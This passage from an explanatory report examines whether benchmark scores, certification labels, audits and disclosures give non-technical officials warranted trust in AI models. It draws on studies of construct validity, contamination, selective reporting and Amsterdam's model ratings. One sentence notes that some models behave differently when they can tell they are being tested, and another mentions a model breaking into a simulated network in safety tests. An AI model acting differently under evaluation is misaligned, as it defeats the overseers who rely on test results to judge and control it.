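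Neither figure estimates how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working alone and without tools answered 90.8% of a sample of the final questions correctly, but nobody tested whether they would be right 16 times in a row. More than half of the questions include an image, and errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, which are closer to the official's letters, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% by the strict standard.

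### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Readers use a benchmark's name, such as "reasoning" or "bias", to decide what a score applies to. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe traits such as personality directly.

Developers of tests for people validate each test for a particular use. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, notes that a test designed for research may be unsuitable in a clinic. If one person scores lower than another in science literacy, the developers also have to show that the difference is not due to mathematical ability, general intelligence or chance. Benchmark developers more often collect a very large number of questions and hope to cover the whole ability. Having many questions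 makes scores precise, but no list can cover every situation that calls for reasoning, and even a long one may leave out something important.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Even a realistic-looking source can distort a test. Problems from an exam that bans calculators, for example, use easy numbers, so a good score does not show that a model can handle awkward ones.

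A benchmark may be valid even without published evidence. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what they claim to by running 53 models on 56 of them. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models more similarly than benchmarks that measure different things. After excluding eight benchmarks that had technical problems or showed too little difference between models, the researchers found that "reasoning" tests agreed with "knowledge" tests about as well as with other "reasoning" tests. High scores on both may therefore give a buyer no more information than a high score on one.

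Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, as those with the same label often ranked models quite differently. The benchmarks may still be well made, since a word like "bias" can cover several separate things. But a model that does well on one bias test may do badly on another, so the official cannot assume that a "low bias" result will apply to the city's letters.

BBQ, a well-known bias test, seems to measure something other than bias, because its accuracy scores agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

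Test format also mattered. Whether two benchmarks had the same format, such as multiple choice or free text marked by a language model, was a better predictor of how closely their rankings agreed than whether they claimed to measure the same thing. The official therefore has another reason to be careful with MMLU, since it is multiple choice and letters are free text.

### How far general ability helps a buyer

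The best defence of benchmark scores is that good models tend to be good at most things. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 leaderboard of 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks for AI agents. Across the 96 model versions with complete scores, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A single combined score could account for 79.4% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a corresponding figure of 90% for 19 models on five older benchmarks.

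So the official's 88% is some evidence of how well the model writes letters. A model that scored 40% on MMLU would probably write worse ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one number for each model's overall capability predicts its benchmark scores well, although one model may be better at coding and another at interpreting images.

Even a correlation of 0.79 allows large prediction errors. Suppose the share of sound letters a model writes correlated this strongly with its MMLU score and had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across models. A prediction based on MMLU would still typically be wrong by about 6 points. That is accurate enough to rule out a very weak model, but not to choose between two models that score 86% and 88% on MMLU.

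Much of the correlation also comes from comparing old models with new ones. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Buyers rarely choose between a current model and one from two years ago, and models of the same age differ less in general ability. Zhu also found that several factors predicted scores on the four work-related benchmarks slightly better than one general factor did, at least with the best-fitting statistical methods.

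Benchmarks agree less about how models rank when they test AI agents. *Messier* (2026), which collects results from many agent benchmarks, found that a single component explained only 25% to 33.5% of the variation in how they ranked models. Gaps in the data may have lowered those figures. When the researchers combined the benchmarks into five broad groups, such as programming and office work, one component explained 54.8%.

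Even a perfect correlation would only tell the official which model is best, not whether it is good enough. Every model might write 20 fewer sound letters per 100 in Dutch than in English, which would leave their ranking unchanged. To find out how good the best model is, someone has to check its work on the city's own letters. Ludwig and colleagues similarly advise economists who use language models to label texts to have people label a small sample too. If 44 of 50 trial letters were sound, the official would have a second figure of 88%, this one measured on letters, with a margin of error of about nine points.

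## Whether readers have reason to believe a result

An official who has the city's own staff check 50 trial letters knows where the resulting 88% came from. The 88% on MMLU came from someone else, probably the company that sells the model. The official would learn nothing from that score if it was wrong or made up, even if the test had measured letter-writing.

Results therefore have to be sound, and readers have to believe sound results more readily than unsound ones. Two 2026 survey experiments studied what makes people trust medical AI, which patients can rarely check for themselves.

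### What patients respond to

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The labels differed in eight ways, including the app's accuracy, whether a regulator had approved it and whether a health care provider would check its results. In one experiment, each patient rated four labels, one at a time, on five-point scales.

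Compared with low performance, high performance increased trust in the app's results (odds ratio 1.48), and regulatory approval increased patients' intention to use the app (odds ratio 1.73). The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied. If half of patients would trust a low-performing app, the odds are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.48 makes them 1.48 to 1, so about 60% would trust a high-performing one. An odds ratio of 1.73 would raise the share who intend to use the app from 50% to 63%.

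Approval did not significantly increase agreement with the statement "I would trust the results from this AI device", but it reduced patients' doubts about the device and their wish for a second opinion. The analysis may understate the effect of approval because it adjusted for how credible patients found the label, which approval had also increased.

The same patients also each saw 16 pairs of labels and said which device in each pair they would trust more. In this kind of experiment, called a conjoint or discrete choice experiment, researchers vary several features at once and use people's choices to work out how much each feature matters.

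| Information on the label | Increase in the chance that patients trusted the device more (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Regulatory approval, rather than no mention of it | 19.3 |
| High rather than low performance | 16.6 |
| Checks by a health care provider, rather than no mention of them | 15.5 |
| Advantage over usual care, rather than no mention of it | 14.1 |
| Data sharing only if patients opt in, rather than unless they opt out | 9.0 |
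| Endorsement by medical experts, rather than no mention of it | 7.3 |
| External rather than internal validation | 2.8 |
| Proactive rather than reactive safety audits | 0.1 (not significant) |

External validation means testing a system on data from outside the setting where its makers developed it. It is one of the best reasons to believe that an accuracy figure will apply elsewhere, but it barely affected patients' choices. In the rating experiment, it had no detectable effect on trust in the device or in the information on the label.

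Zhu and colleagues suggest that validation and auditing were too abstract for patients to connect with their own care. Phrases such as "tested and evaluated" may also have reassured patients whichever version they read. The instructions for the choices also said that the patient's own provider had recommended the device, so some patients may have assumed that someone competent had already checked it.

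In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) ran a larger conjoint experiment. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic where an AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person compared six pairs of visits, with the features of each visit chosen at random.

Performance mattered most. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. Having a clinician present added 18.4 points. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious hospital group, added 11.1 points each. Certification by the local hospital added only 7.8 points, even though a local check can show whether the system works where the patient will be treated.

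Performance outweighed approval in this experiment but not in the smartwatch choices about trust. The difference may come from the range of performance options, which ran from "worse than a general practitioner" to "better than a specialist". That range is very wide, and a narrower one would have made performance look less important. Such rankings depend on how much the researchers let each feature vary.

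Neither experiment shows whether people would doubt a performance claim. Both presented performance as a fact about the imaginary system, so participants had little need for regulatory approval as evidence of accuracy. A real patient may get the performance figure from the manufacturer and may believe it because a regulator approved the system. To test this, researchers would have to check whether the same figure has more influence when the system is approved. Both studies instead reported the effect of each feature averaged over the others.

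### Conflicting results on certification labels

A certification label summarises an audit in a mark that people can recognise at a glance. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested an existing label, the Digital Trust Label, which belongs to the non-profit Swiss Digital Initiative foundation. They surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, who each chose one high-stakes and one low-stakes use of AI and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. After learning about the label, participants rated the same uses again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

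Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses, such as medical diagnosis and hiring, and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones, such as music recommendations. However, the study had no control group that rated the AI twice without a label. Between the two ratings, participants answered a question about whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, which could have suggested the answer the researchers expected. The foundation helped pay for the sample, though the researchers report that they designed and analysed the study independently.

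The label's 35 criteria also don't include accuracy. They cover security, data protection, reliability (the example given is keeping the service running) and fair treatment of users. The label therefore gives people who worry about leaked medical records good reason to trust a diagnostic system more, but no more reason to believe its diagnosis. Some of the 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed this, and said that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

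*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided the before-and-after problem by comparing separate groups. In the largest of its three experiments, 846 participants recruited to represent the UK population rated imaginary systems for jobs such as screening applicants or recommending music. Trust in a system's competence averaged 5.06 out of 7 with a label and 4.27 without one. Intention to use the system averaged 4.04 with a label and 3.40 without. The label's effect was about the same for high and low stakes, unlike in the Swiss survey.

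Some of that gap may reflect a penalty for having no label. People in the comparison group read that some AI systems had earned a certification label and that this one had not. Most real products without a label don't draw attention to its absence.

In another of the experiments, a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain label did. People may have learned from the list what the certificate covered. The added detail may also have raised trust regardless of its content, as highlighting random words did in Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews.

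In a preregistered online experiment, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024, *In seal we trust?*) found that seals on AI systems did not change average trust but did increase trust among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal.

The issuer's reputation may explain part of the conflict. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, found that the choice of certifying organisation contributed most to how trustworthy a system seemed, while self-certification had a negligible effect. In the Swiss survey, 49% of answers about who should award a label named the government, 37% named non-governmental organisations and 5% named a company. Practitioners interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also considered the labelling authority's credibility important, but they disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves.

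A label may also do little for a product that people already trust. In *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites*, Adam, Lins and colleagues (2024) found that certificates did not make people more likely to register with a website that already seemed trustworthy enough. If AI works the same way, a label would help an unknown supplier more than a famous one. The experiment is also useful because it covered what people do, while the others in this group mostly asked people how they felt about systems they could not use.

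The effect may fade as people use a system. The AI vendor OwnYourAI summarises an experiment called *Certified But Imperfect*, in which 644 people worked with certified or uncertified systems. Before use, certification raised average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. The advantage in trust faded with experience, and unreliable systems disappointed people more if the systems were certified. This account is second-hand and comes from a company with a commercial interest, but it fits Yin and colleagues' finding that a stated accuracy figure has less influence once people have seen a model at work.

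### Whether a label can produce warranted trust

In most of these experiments, the labelled systems did not exist, and the researchers decided which ones would carry a label. This is a sensible way to test whether a label affects trust. But trust is warranted only if it depends on the system's quality, so the auditor must also refuse to label bad systems.

Suppose 100 suppliers each sell one AI system, and 50 of the systems are good and 50 are poor. A strict auditor passes 90% of the good systems and 10% of the poor ones. A lax auditor passes 96% of the good ones and 80% of the poor ones.

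| | Share of labelled systems that are good | Share of unlabelled systems that are good |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strict auditor, all suppliers apply | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Strict auditor, one in five suppliers applies | 9 of 10 (90%) | 41 of 90 (46%) |
| Lax auditor, all suppliers apply | 48 of 88 (55%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |

A buyer who knows nothing about the auditor will trust the label equally in all three cases. If the auditor is strict, that trust is largely warranted, because a poor system would probably have failed. If the auditor is lax, the buyer learns almost nothing from the label, because half of all the systems were already good and most of the others pass too. If the auditor passed everyone who paid, the label would be like the salesperson's invented report, which gave a score of 88 regardless of what the model could do.

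Even a perfect auditor could not solve the problem in the second row. When labels are voluntary, most unlabelled systems have never been audited, and buyers can't tell them from the ones that failed. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels are better at signalling trustworthiness than untrustworthiness.

Graded labels can show poor results as well as good ones. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with a green, yellow or red light for high, intermediate or low trustworthiness. Participants trusted products with a green light most and those with a red light least, and people who knew more about AI tended to respond more strongly to the colour. None of them knew what a green light required, because there were no thresholds and the study assigned colours to products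 at random. Participants therefore adjusted their trust to a grade whose basis they could not have checked.

Pfeuffer also found that people rated products without a label about the same as products with a yellow light. Economic theory suggests they should have been more suspicious of the unlabeled products. If suppliers can prove their quality at no cost, the best one will do so. Buyers will then assume that the others are worse, which gives the next best a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst stay silent. But if buyers assume that unlabeled products are average, a supplier whose product would earn a red light gains by leaving it unlabeled.

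In the rash experiment, people may have assumed the worst when they had no information about an AI's training data. They were no more likely to choose an AI in that case than when they read that the data was disproportionately white, male and wealthy. They apparently did care about the data, because they preferred representative data to no information by 11.9 points.

Labels on some products can also make unlabelled ones look worse. In the UK experiment, people who had seen a certified system rated a second, uncertified one 3.92 out of 7 for competence, compared with 4.21 from people who had seen no label. Marking down an uncertified system is reasonable if every supplier has applied to a strict auditor. If only one in five has applied, as in the second row of the table, people will also mark down 40 good systems that nobody has audited.

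### How a published score can be too high

Benchmark scores can be misleading even if nobody lies. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which has many test questions and their answers. If the training text includes a test question, which researchers call contamination, the model may recall the answer without being able to solve similar questions.

Suppose a model can answer 80% of new questions, but 40 of every 100 questions in a test were in its training data and it remembers all their answers. It gets those 40 right, plus 48 of the other 60, and scores 88%. An official would have no way to tell this score from that of a model that can answer 88% of new questions.

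One way to check for contamination is to test models on new questions of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), using about 1,200 new problems modelled on a popular mathematics benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many of the leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Contamination can therefore distort comparisons between models as well as individual scores, because it helps some models more than others.

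Developers can also raise a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. If 27 equally good versions each had an 80% chance of answering any question correctly, most would score between 78% and 82% on a 500-question test, but the best would typically score between 83% and 84% through luck alone. The published score would then be more than three points too high, even though nobody changed an answer or misreported a score.

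*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on the Arena leaderboard before releasing its Llama 4 models. Arena let some developers test variants in private and choose which results to make public. Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

Developers can legitimately use private testing to learn which version people prefer and then release it. The versions also differ in quality, so the winner is probably better than average. But its winning score partly reflects luck, and the simplest remedy is to test the chosen version again and publish only the new score.

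Other people can catch such errors only if they can repeat the test, which requires the exact version of the model, the questions, the prompts, the settings and the marking rules. Developers update and withdraw models, and many results come from only one party. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn in *Don’t Trust the Process* that competition may tempt developers to misrepresent how well their systems perform, and that outsiders often lack the access needed to find out. Companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security to justify these limits.

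Measures against contamination can make a result harder to check. If an evaluator keeps the questions secret, they are less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or the answer key is right. Publishing the questions makes a score easier to verify, but also easier to inflate. Letting auditors see the secret questions partly solves this problem, though readers then have to trust the auditors.

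### Which version the testers used

An accurate and repeatable result can still mislead people if the testers used the model differently from how its users will. Google's report on its first Gemini models (2023) gave two MMLU scores for Gemini Ultra. With five worked examples in the prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4%. When the models could reason through each question 32 times and combine their answers, Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% and GPT-4 scored 87.3%. Each company could truthfully say that its model scored higher. The first comparison is more relevant to a clerk who asks for one draft and sends it.

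A dispute in autumn 2026 concerned safeguards. Before the US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting. In November, NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* reported that 14% of October's answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

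Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, through which other companies build Claude into their own products. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface, the version ordinary voters would use.

If the web results were comparable, the objection gives little reason to discount Claude's score. But Anthropic was right that the interface matters, because a voter needs the error rate of the public chatbot, while a newspaper that wants to build an election guide on Claude needs the rate for the developer interface, where it may have to add its own safeguards. The two sides could have settled most of the argument by publishing the error rate for each interface separately, with the questions and dates.

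AISI avoided this kind of dispute by stating in the report on its cyber tests that the models' safeguards were off. Some models also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so even a test of the right version may not show how that version behaves in ordinary use.

### Whether these defects reduce trust

Published results can produce warranted trust only if people give a score less weight when they learn that it is contaminated or selectively reported. The experiments on labels offer some indirect evidence that people might do this. Self-certification did little to make systems seem trustworthy, and seals were more effective among people who trusted the issuer. Both findings suggest that people consider who is making a claim.

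Readers seem to consider how a conclusion was reached much less than who reached it. External validation was worth 2.8 points to the smartwatch patients, compared with 19.3 for regulatory approval. This could be sensible, because patients who trust the regulator can leave it to check the validation. But that works only if the regulator did check it, which patients probably don't know.

People trust a model less after they see it do badly, but they would rarely notice from a handful of answers that contamination had raised its score from 80% to 88%.

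None of the experiments described here told people about a defect in the test itself, but one that did would be easy to run. Everyone would see the same answers from the same model and read that it had scored 90%. One group would also read that the developer had tested 27 versions and published the best, another that many of the questions had been in the training data, and a third that an independent laboratory had repeated the test and got the same score. The researchers would record how often each group followed the model when it was right and when it was wrong.

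It is hard to predict how people would respond to the warning. They might ignore it, as many participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study seem to have done with warnings about flattery. They might also dismiss the score entirely, even though a score that is three points too high still separates a good model from a very bad one. Knowing about the defects may not change behaviour, since some researchers distrust leaderboards and still use them.

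### Independent audits and the demand for disclosure

In an audit, someone with the time, skills and access to check a result does so for the reader. The auditor may be an employee of the company, a contractor or an independent party. Internal auditors can see more, but companies often keep the findings private, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone acted on them. Independent auditors have less reason to please the company but may not get the access they need.

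*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors get secure access to confidential information at leading AI companies and use it to verify the companies' claims about safety and security. The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditors.

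An assurance level describes how thoroughly someone checked a system, separately from what they found. A system could have a poor safety result with high assurance, so buyers need to know both the result and its assurance level. The official should prefer a well-verified score of 84% to an unverified 88% if they suspect that selection or leaked questions could account for the extra four points.

Reporting the assurance level separately from the result would also avoid a weakness of simple labels, which show that a system passed but not how demanding the audit was. But the difference between levels is a procedural detail, and patients in the smartwatch experiment largely ignored such details. Assurance levels may be more useful to regulators, insurers and large buyers, who could require a minimum level on behalf of everyone else.

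In a June 2026 poll, 89% of US adults backed mandatory disclosure of AI safety tests. That is a strong reason for a legislator to act, but it does not show that people would read the results, understand them or choose better systems. People can reasonably support disclosure in the hope that experts and journalists will read the results for them.

Wischnewski and colleagues found that, of the seals they asked about, participants most wanted those that verified the AI system but understood them least.

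*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use disclosed information about AI systems. In tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Some systems were "lemons", the economists' term for products with hidden defects. One group saw no information about the systems' quality, another saw their accuracy, and a third saw their accuracy and data quality.

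Without any information, people delegated too little when low-quality systems ("lemons") were rare and too much when they were common. Accuracy figures didn't change how often people delegated, but they helped people pick better systems. The improvement was large enough to make up for a doubling in the number of lemons. The figures helped less when lemons dominated the market.

People with full information about the AI systems avoided the low-quality ones but still delegated only about 58% of their decisions, even though the systems they chose were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating every decision. They knew from the disclosures which systems were good, but many still preferred to decide for themselves.

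These participants also had an advantage over ordinary buyers, because the researchers supplied the figures and had no product to sell. Erlei and colleagues point out that real suppliers have reasons to reveal favourable information and hide the rest. If a law required companies to publish safety tests but let them choose which ones, people could have more information without being better able to tell which systems to trust.

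Disclosure can help even people who never read it. Erlei and colleagues cite research on restaurants in which prominent hygiene grades improved kitchen practices and drew customers to cleaner places. Similarly, a company that has to publish its safety results may fix a problem before anyone sees it, which would make users safer even if their trust didn't change.

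## How decision-makers without technical training make sense of results

A disclosure law could give the city official an accurate, well-audited score. The official would still have to use it to make a decision, and the last of the five premises is that readers can do this.

### Sensemaking and gist

Sensemaking means turning scattered or technical evidence into an understanding that people can act on. Karl Weick, an American organisational psychologist, brought the idea into the study of organisations in the late 1960s. Most theorists concentrated on how organisations make decisions, but Weick wanted them to look at how people come to understand their situation. In 2005, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld defined sensemaking as "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing".

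A plausible account can be wrong and still help people act. Weick used to tell a story about soldiers lost in the Alps who found a map and followed it back to camp, where they discovered that it showed the Pyrenees. An official who wrongly decides that a score of 88% means "almost an expert" can likewise act on that belief, and may even end up with a good model.

Weick was also interested in equivocal information, which people can reasonably interpret in several ways. An official who hasn't seen the score can look it up, but adding a second decimal place won't help them decide whether it means "almost an expert" or "wrong about one letter in eight".

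The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people form two mental versions of information at the same time. The verbatim version keeps the exact words or numbers, and the gist is the bottom-line meaning. *A New Look at Vaccination Behaviors and Intentions* applies the theory to flu vaccines and stresses that a gist is not an impulsive reaction or a mental shortcut. Gists also vary in precision. The simplest kind is a category, such as "essentially no risk", and a more precise kind puts things in order. For the official, the verbatim version is 88%, an ordered gist is "better than the model we have now", and a categorical one is "fine if someone checks".

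According to the theory, people tend to act on the gist even when they know the exact number. This is often sensible. Suppose a civil servant takes 20 minutes to write a letter and 5 minutes to check a draft, and the check catches every fault. Writing 100 letters without a model takes 2,000 minutes. With a model that gets 88 of them right, checking takes 500 minutes and rewriting the other 12 takes 240, for a total of 740. With a model that gets 80 right, the total is 900. A model would save some time even if only 26 of its drafts were sound. The official therefore only needs to know that the model is "fine if someone checks", because the difference between 80% and 88% hardly affects the decision.

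People are especially sensitive to the difference between none and some. *When Irrational Biases Are Smart* uses this to explain a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Allais then replaced an 89% chance of $1 million in both options with an 89% chance of nothing. That leaves an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people then prefer the chance of $5 million. Making the same change to both options should not affect which is better. But in the first choice only the gamble can leave people with nothing, while in the second both options can.

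Readers may react the same way to safety results. They may take "no failures in 500 attempts" to mean that a model doesn't fail, and "one failure in 500 attempts" to mean that it sometimes does. But the two results are similar evidence, because a model that fails once in 500 attempts on average would have no failures in a test of that length about 37% of the time.

Readers can also take different gists from the same number. *The development and testing of a brief (‘gist-based’) supplementary colorectal cancer screening leaflet* describes gist as subjective and lists emotional state, world view and basic skills among the influences on it. A manager with a backlog of letters may take 88% to mean "right nearly nine times in ten", while an official who once saw a resident lose a payment may take it, just as accurately, to mean "wrong about one time in eight".

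### Whether more detail makes a result harder to use

Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that decision-makers rarely lack technical detail, and that highly technical results with little context can leave them less sure what to do.

Schwartz and Waters attribute this to research on communication between experts and lay people, but both works they cite are about fuzzy-trace theory. The theory does predict that exact figures alone will not convey their meaning, but whether additional figures do harm is a separate question. *Predicting User Engagement in Health Misinformation Correction on Social Media Platforms*, which also draws on the theory, says only that detailed information without context "may be counterproductive".

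Much of the related health research tests the effect of telling readers what information means. *The effect of a supplementary ('gist-based') information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge* cites two randomised trials in which materials that emphasised the gist improved comprehension. Its own leaflet on bowel cancer screening puts a phrase beside the number, as in "most people [98 out of 100]", so that readers who can't tell whether 98 is a lot are given a judgement along with the exact figure.

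Replacing numbers with words can mislead readers. *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information*, an Australian study of medicine leaflets, cites evidence that consumers want percentages and that they widely overestimate risks described in words. An official who reads that a model makes "occasional" errors could likewise overestimate how often it makes them.

A clear gist can also persuade people without improving their judgment. *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* describes an experiment by Cozmuta and colleagues on icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols that show how many people in a group a treatment helps or harms. Patients were most likely to take a new medicine when the arrays also explained the gist of its risks and benefits, especially patients less comfortable with numbers. This is a good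 result if the patients should take the medicine, but the same technique could make people more willing to rely on a bad AI system.

The evidence from AI suggests that the main thing readers lack is context. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, adding "correct 5 out of 10 times" to a 50% accuracy figure stopped the figure from raising trust. When practitioners described their needs for *Evaluation Cards*, it was mainly policy people who asked whether the documentation was complete enough to interpret a score. They wanted more information, but of a different kind. Schwartz and Waters are probably right that a precise figure is little use to someone who can't compare it with anything, but this doesn't mean that officials should get less detail.

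### Amsterdam's attempt to make scores readable

Amsterdam's city government faced this problem when it wanted to choose language models for its staff. To find out what the city cared about, Samson and colleagues, several of whom work for the city, first set up an advisory board of nine internal experts, including AI project managers, policymakers, a diversity and inclusion officer and a sustainability officer.

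In March 2025, seven of the nine completed a questionnaire. They first answered an open question about which values mattered most when a government uses language models, then rated ten listed values from 1 to 5. Six gave inclusion a 5, and five gave factuality a 5. Cost averaged 3.7, and knowledge of Dutch culture and of the city's own data came last.

Discussion changed the priorities. Board members said they could accept a model that failed to answer a question as long as it was honest about its limits, so honesty became a separate criterion. In the final framework, social bias and energy use ranked joint first and factuality third.

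The researchers also interviewed 18 people across the city administration, including data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers. Even technically skilled interviewees found leaderboards confusing and overloaded with information. Some people in technical jobs did not know MMLU or ARC, two widely used benchmarks. Interviewees struggled to tell what a score would mean for their own project. Some teams wanted more political guidance on choosing models for sensitive work.

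Interviewees also said that raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest-scoring model and pass over others that might work equally well and fit the city's values better. This is an understandable way to deal with a number one can't interpret, since people can see that 88 is higher than 87 without knowing what MMLU measures.

A survey similar to the board's questionnaire was answered by 429 users of the city's internal chat assistant. They put quality and factuality first by a large margin and cared much less than the board about sustainability and inclusion. Samson and colleagues suggest that users may not yet be aware of the wider risks, but they did not investigate the reasons for the difference. Perhaps people who use the assistant every day notice its wrong answers more than its electricity use. The researchers used the survey mainly to check that they had not missed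 anything crucial, so their overall result mostly reflects the board's priorities.

The city then built a public overview of more than 30 models. It converts quality scores into coloured ratings from 1 to 5. The factuality rating combines three benchmarks, including MMLU, each shortened to 100 questions and machine-translated into Dutch. The honesty rating reflects how often a model acknowledged its limits on 530 Dutch prompts that it should not simply answer, for instance because they contain a false premise. Icons show bias by age, gender, disability and origin, with stronger colours for more bias. Cost and energy use appear as actual amounts, and a label shows how open the developer is about the training data.

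| Model | Factuality rating | Honesty rating | Honesty prompts handled properly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 14% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 2 | 21% |
| Mistral Medium 2505 | 4 | 2 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 43% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3 | 3 | 41% |

The ratings remove small differences that might otherwise decide which model an official chooses. GPT-5, Mistral Medium and Mistral Large scored 0.76, 0.75 and 0.71 on factuality, and all three got a rating of 4. An official who sees a tie has a reason to look at the next column, where GPT-5 did worst of all the models tested. They might also notice that GPT-4o cost about ten times as much per prompt as Mistral Small, which had the same honesty rating and a factuality rating only one point lower.

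But the ratings can mislead. A 3 for honesty looks like a pass, and it was the highest rating any model got, but GPT-4o got it while handling fewer than half the prompts properly. For text simplification, the test closest to writing clear letters, 27 of 31 models got a 4, so the rating does little to help readers choose between them. GEITje, a small Dutch model, got the only 5 on that test but a 1 for factuality. Any system of cut-offs can also put two models with almost identical scores a full point apart.

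Samson and colleagues recognise the danger of oversimplifying and recommend using the overview to draw up a shortlist, then testing on the actual task and consulting experts. Offering both simpler and fuller views of the same results is becoming more common. For example, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) has a plain-language "nutrition label" for newcomers and detailed metrics for specialists.

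Samson and colleagues report no test of whether the overview improves decisions. The advisory board approved it before publication, but board members had helped choose the criteria, so they were likely to understand it better than other officials would. In a simple experiment, researchers could show raw scores to half of a group of officials and the ratings to the other half, then ask everyone to choose a model for a job to which the top scorer was badly suited. They would then compare how many in each group chose the top scorer.

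### How specialists use scores

Technical training helps less than one might expect. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in September 2024 and found that they used low scores to rule models out more often than high scores to rule them in. One interviewee described a very poor result as a "hammer blow" that could end a project. Another said they had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product based on a benchmark, so the influence of even bad scores varied.

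The asymmetry makes sense if a test measures a skill that a good model needs but that is not enough by itself. Suppose 40 of 100 models would write good enough letters. 38 of those 40 pass a Dutch grammar test, but so do 30 of the 60 unsuitable models. Of the 32 models that fail, 30 (94%) are unsuitable, while only 38 (56%) of the 68 that pass are suitable. The official can rule out the models that fail with some confidence, but still has to find out which of the others write good enough letters.

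In tests for dangerous capabilities, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's simulated network, that proved the model was able to do it. A failure would have been weaker evidence that it lacked the ability, since the testers might not have found the right prompt or given the model enough time.

People in product and policy roles also needed to know whether a model was good enough, but benchmarks only showed which model was better. One interviewee imagined a test of legal skills on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. A law firm would not know whether to use the models now or wait until they reached 95%. If lawyers scored 60%, the models would be doing very well. Many interviewees therefore wanted scores to come with a human baseline. A baseline would also help the official, because 88 sound letters in 100 looks good if civil servants manage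 80 and bad if they manage 97.

Another interviewee compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person's changes from week to week but is little help in judging which of two people is healthier. Most practitioners in product and policy supplemented public benchmarks with other evidence, such as their own tests or trials with users. An official without engineers to build a test can at least ask colleagues to try the model.

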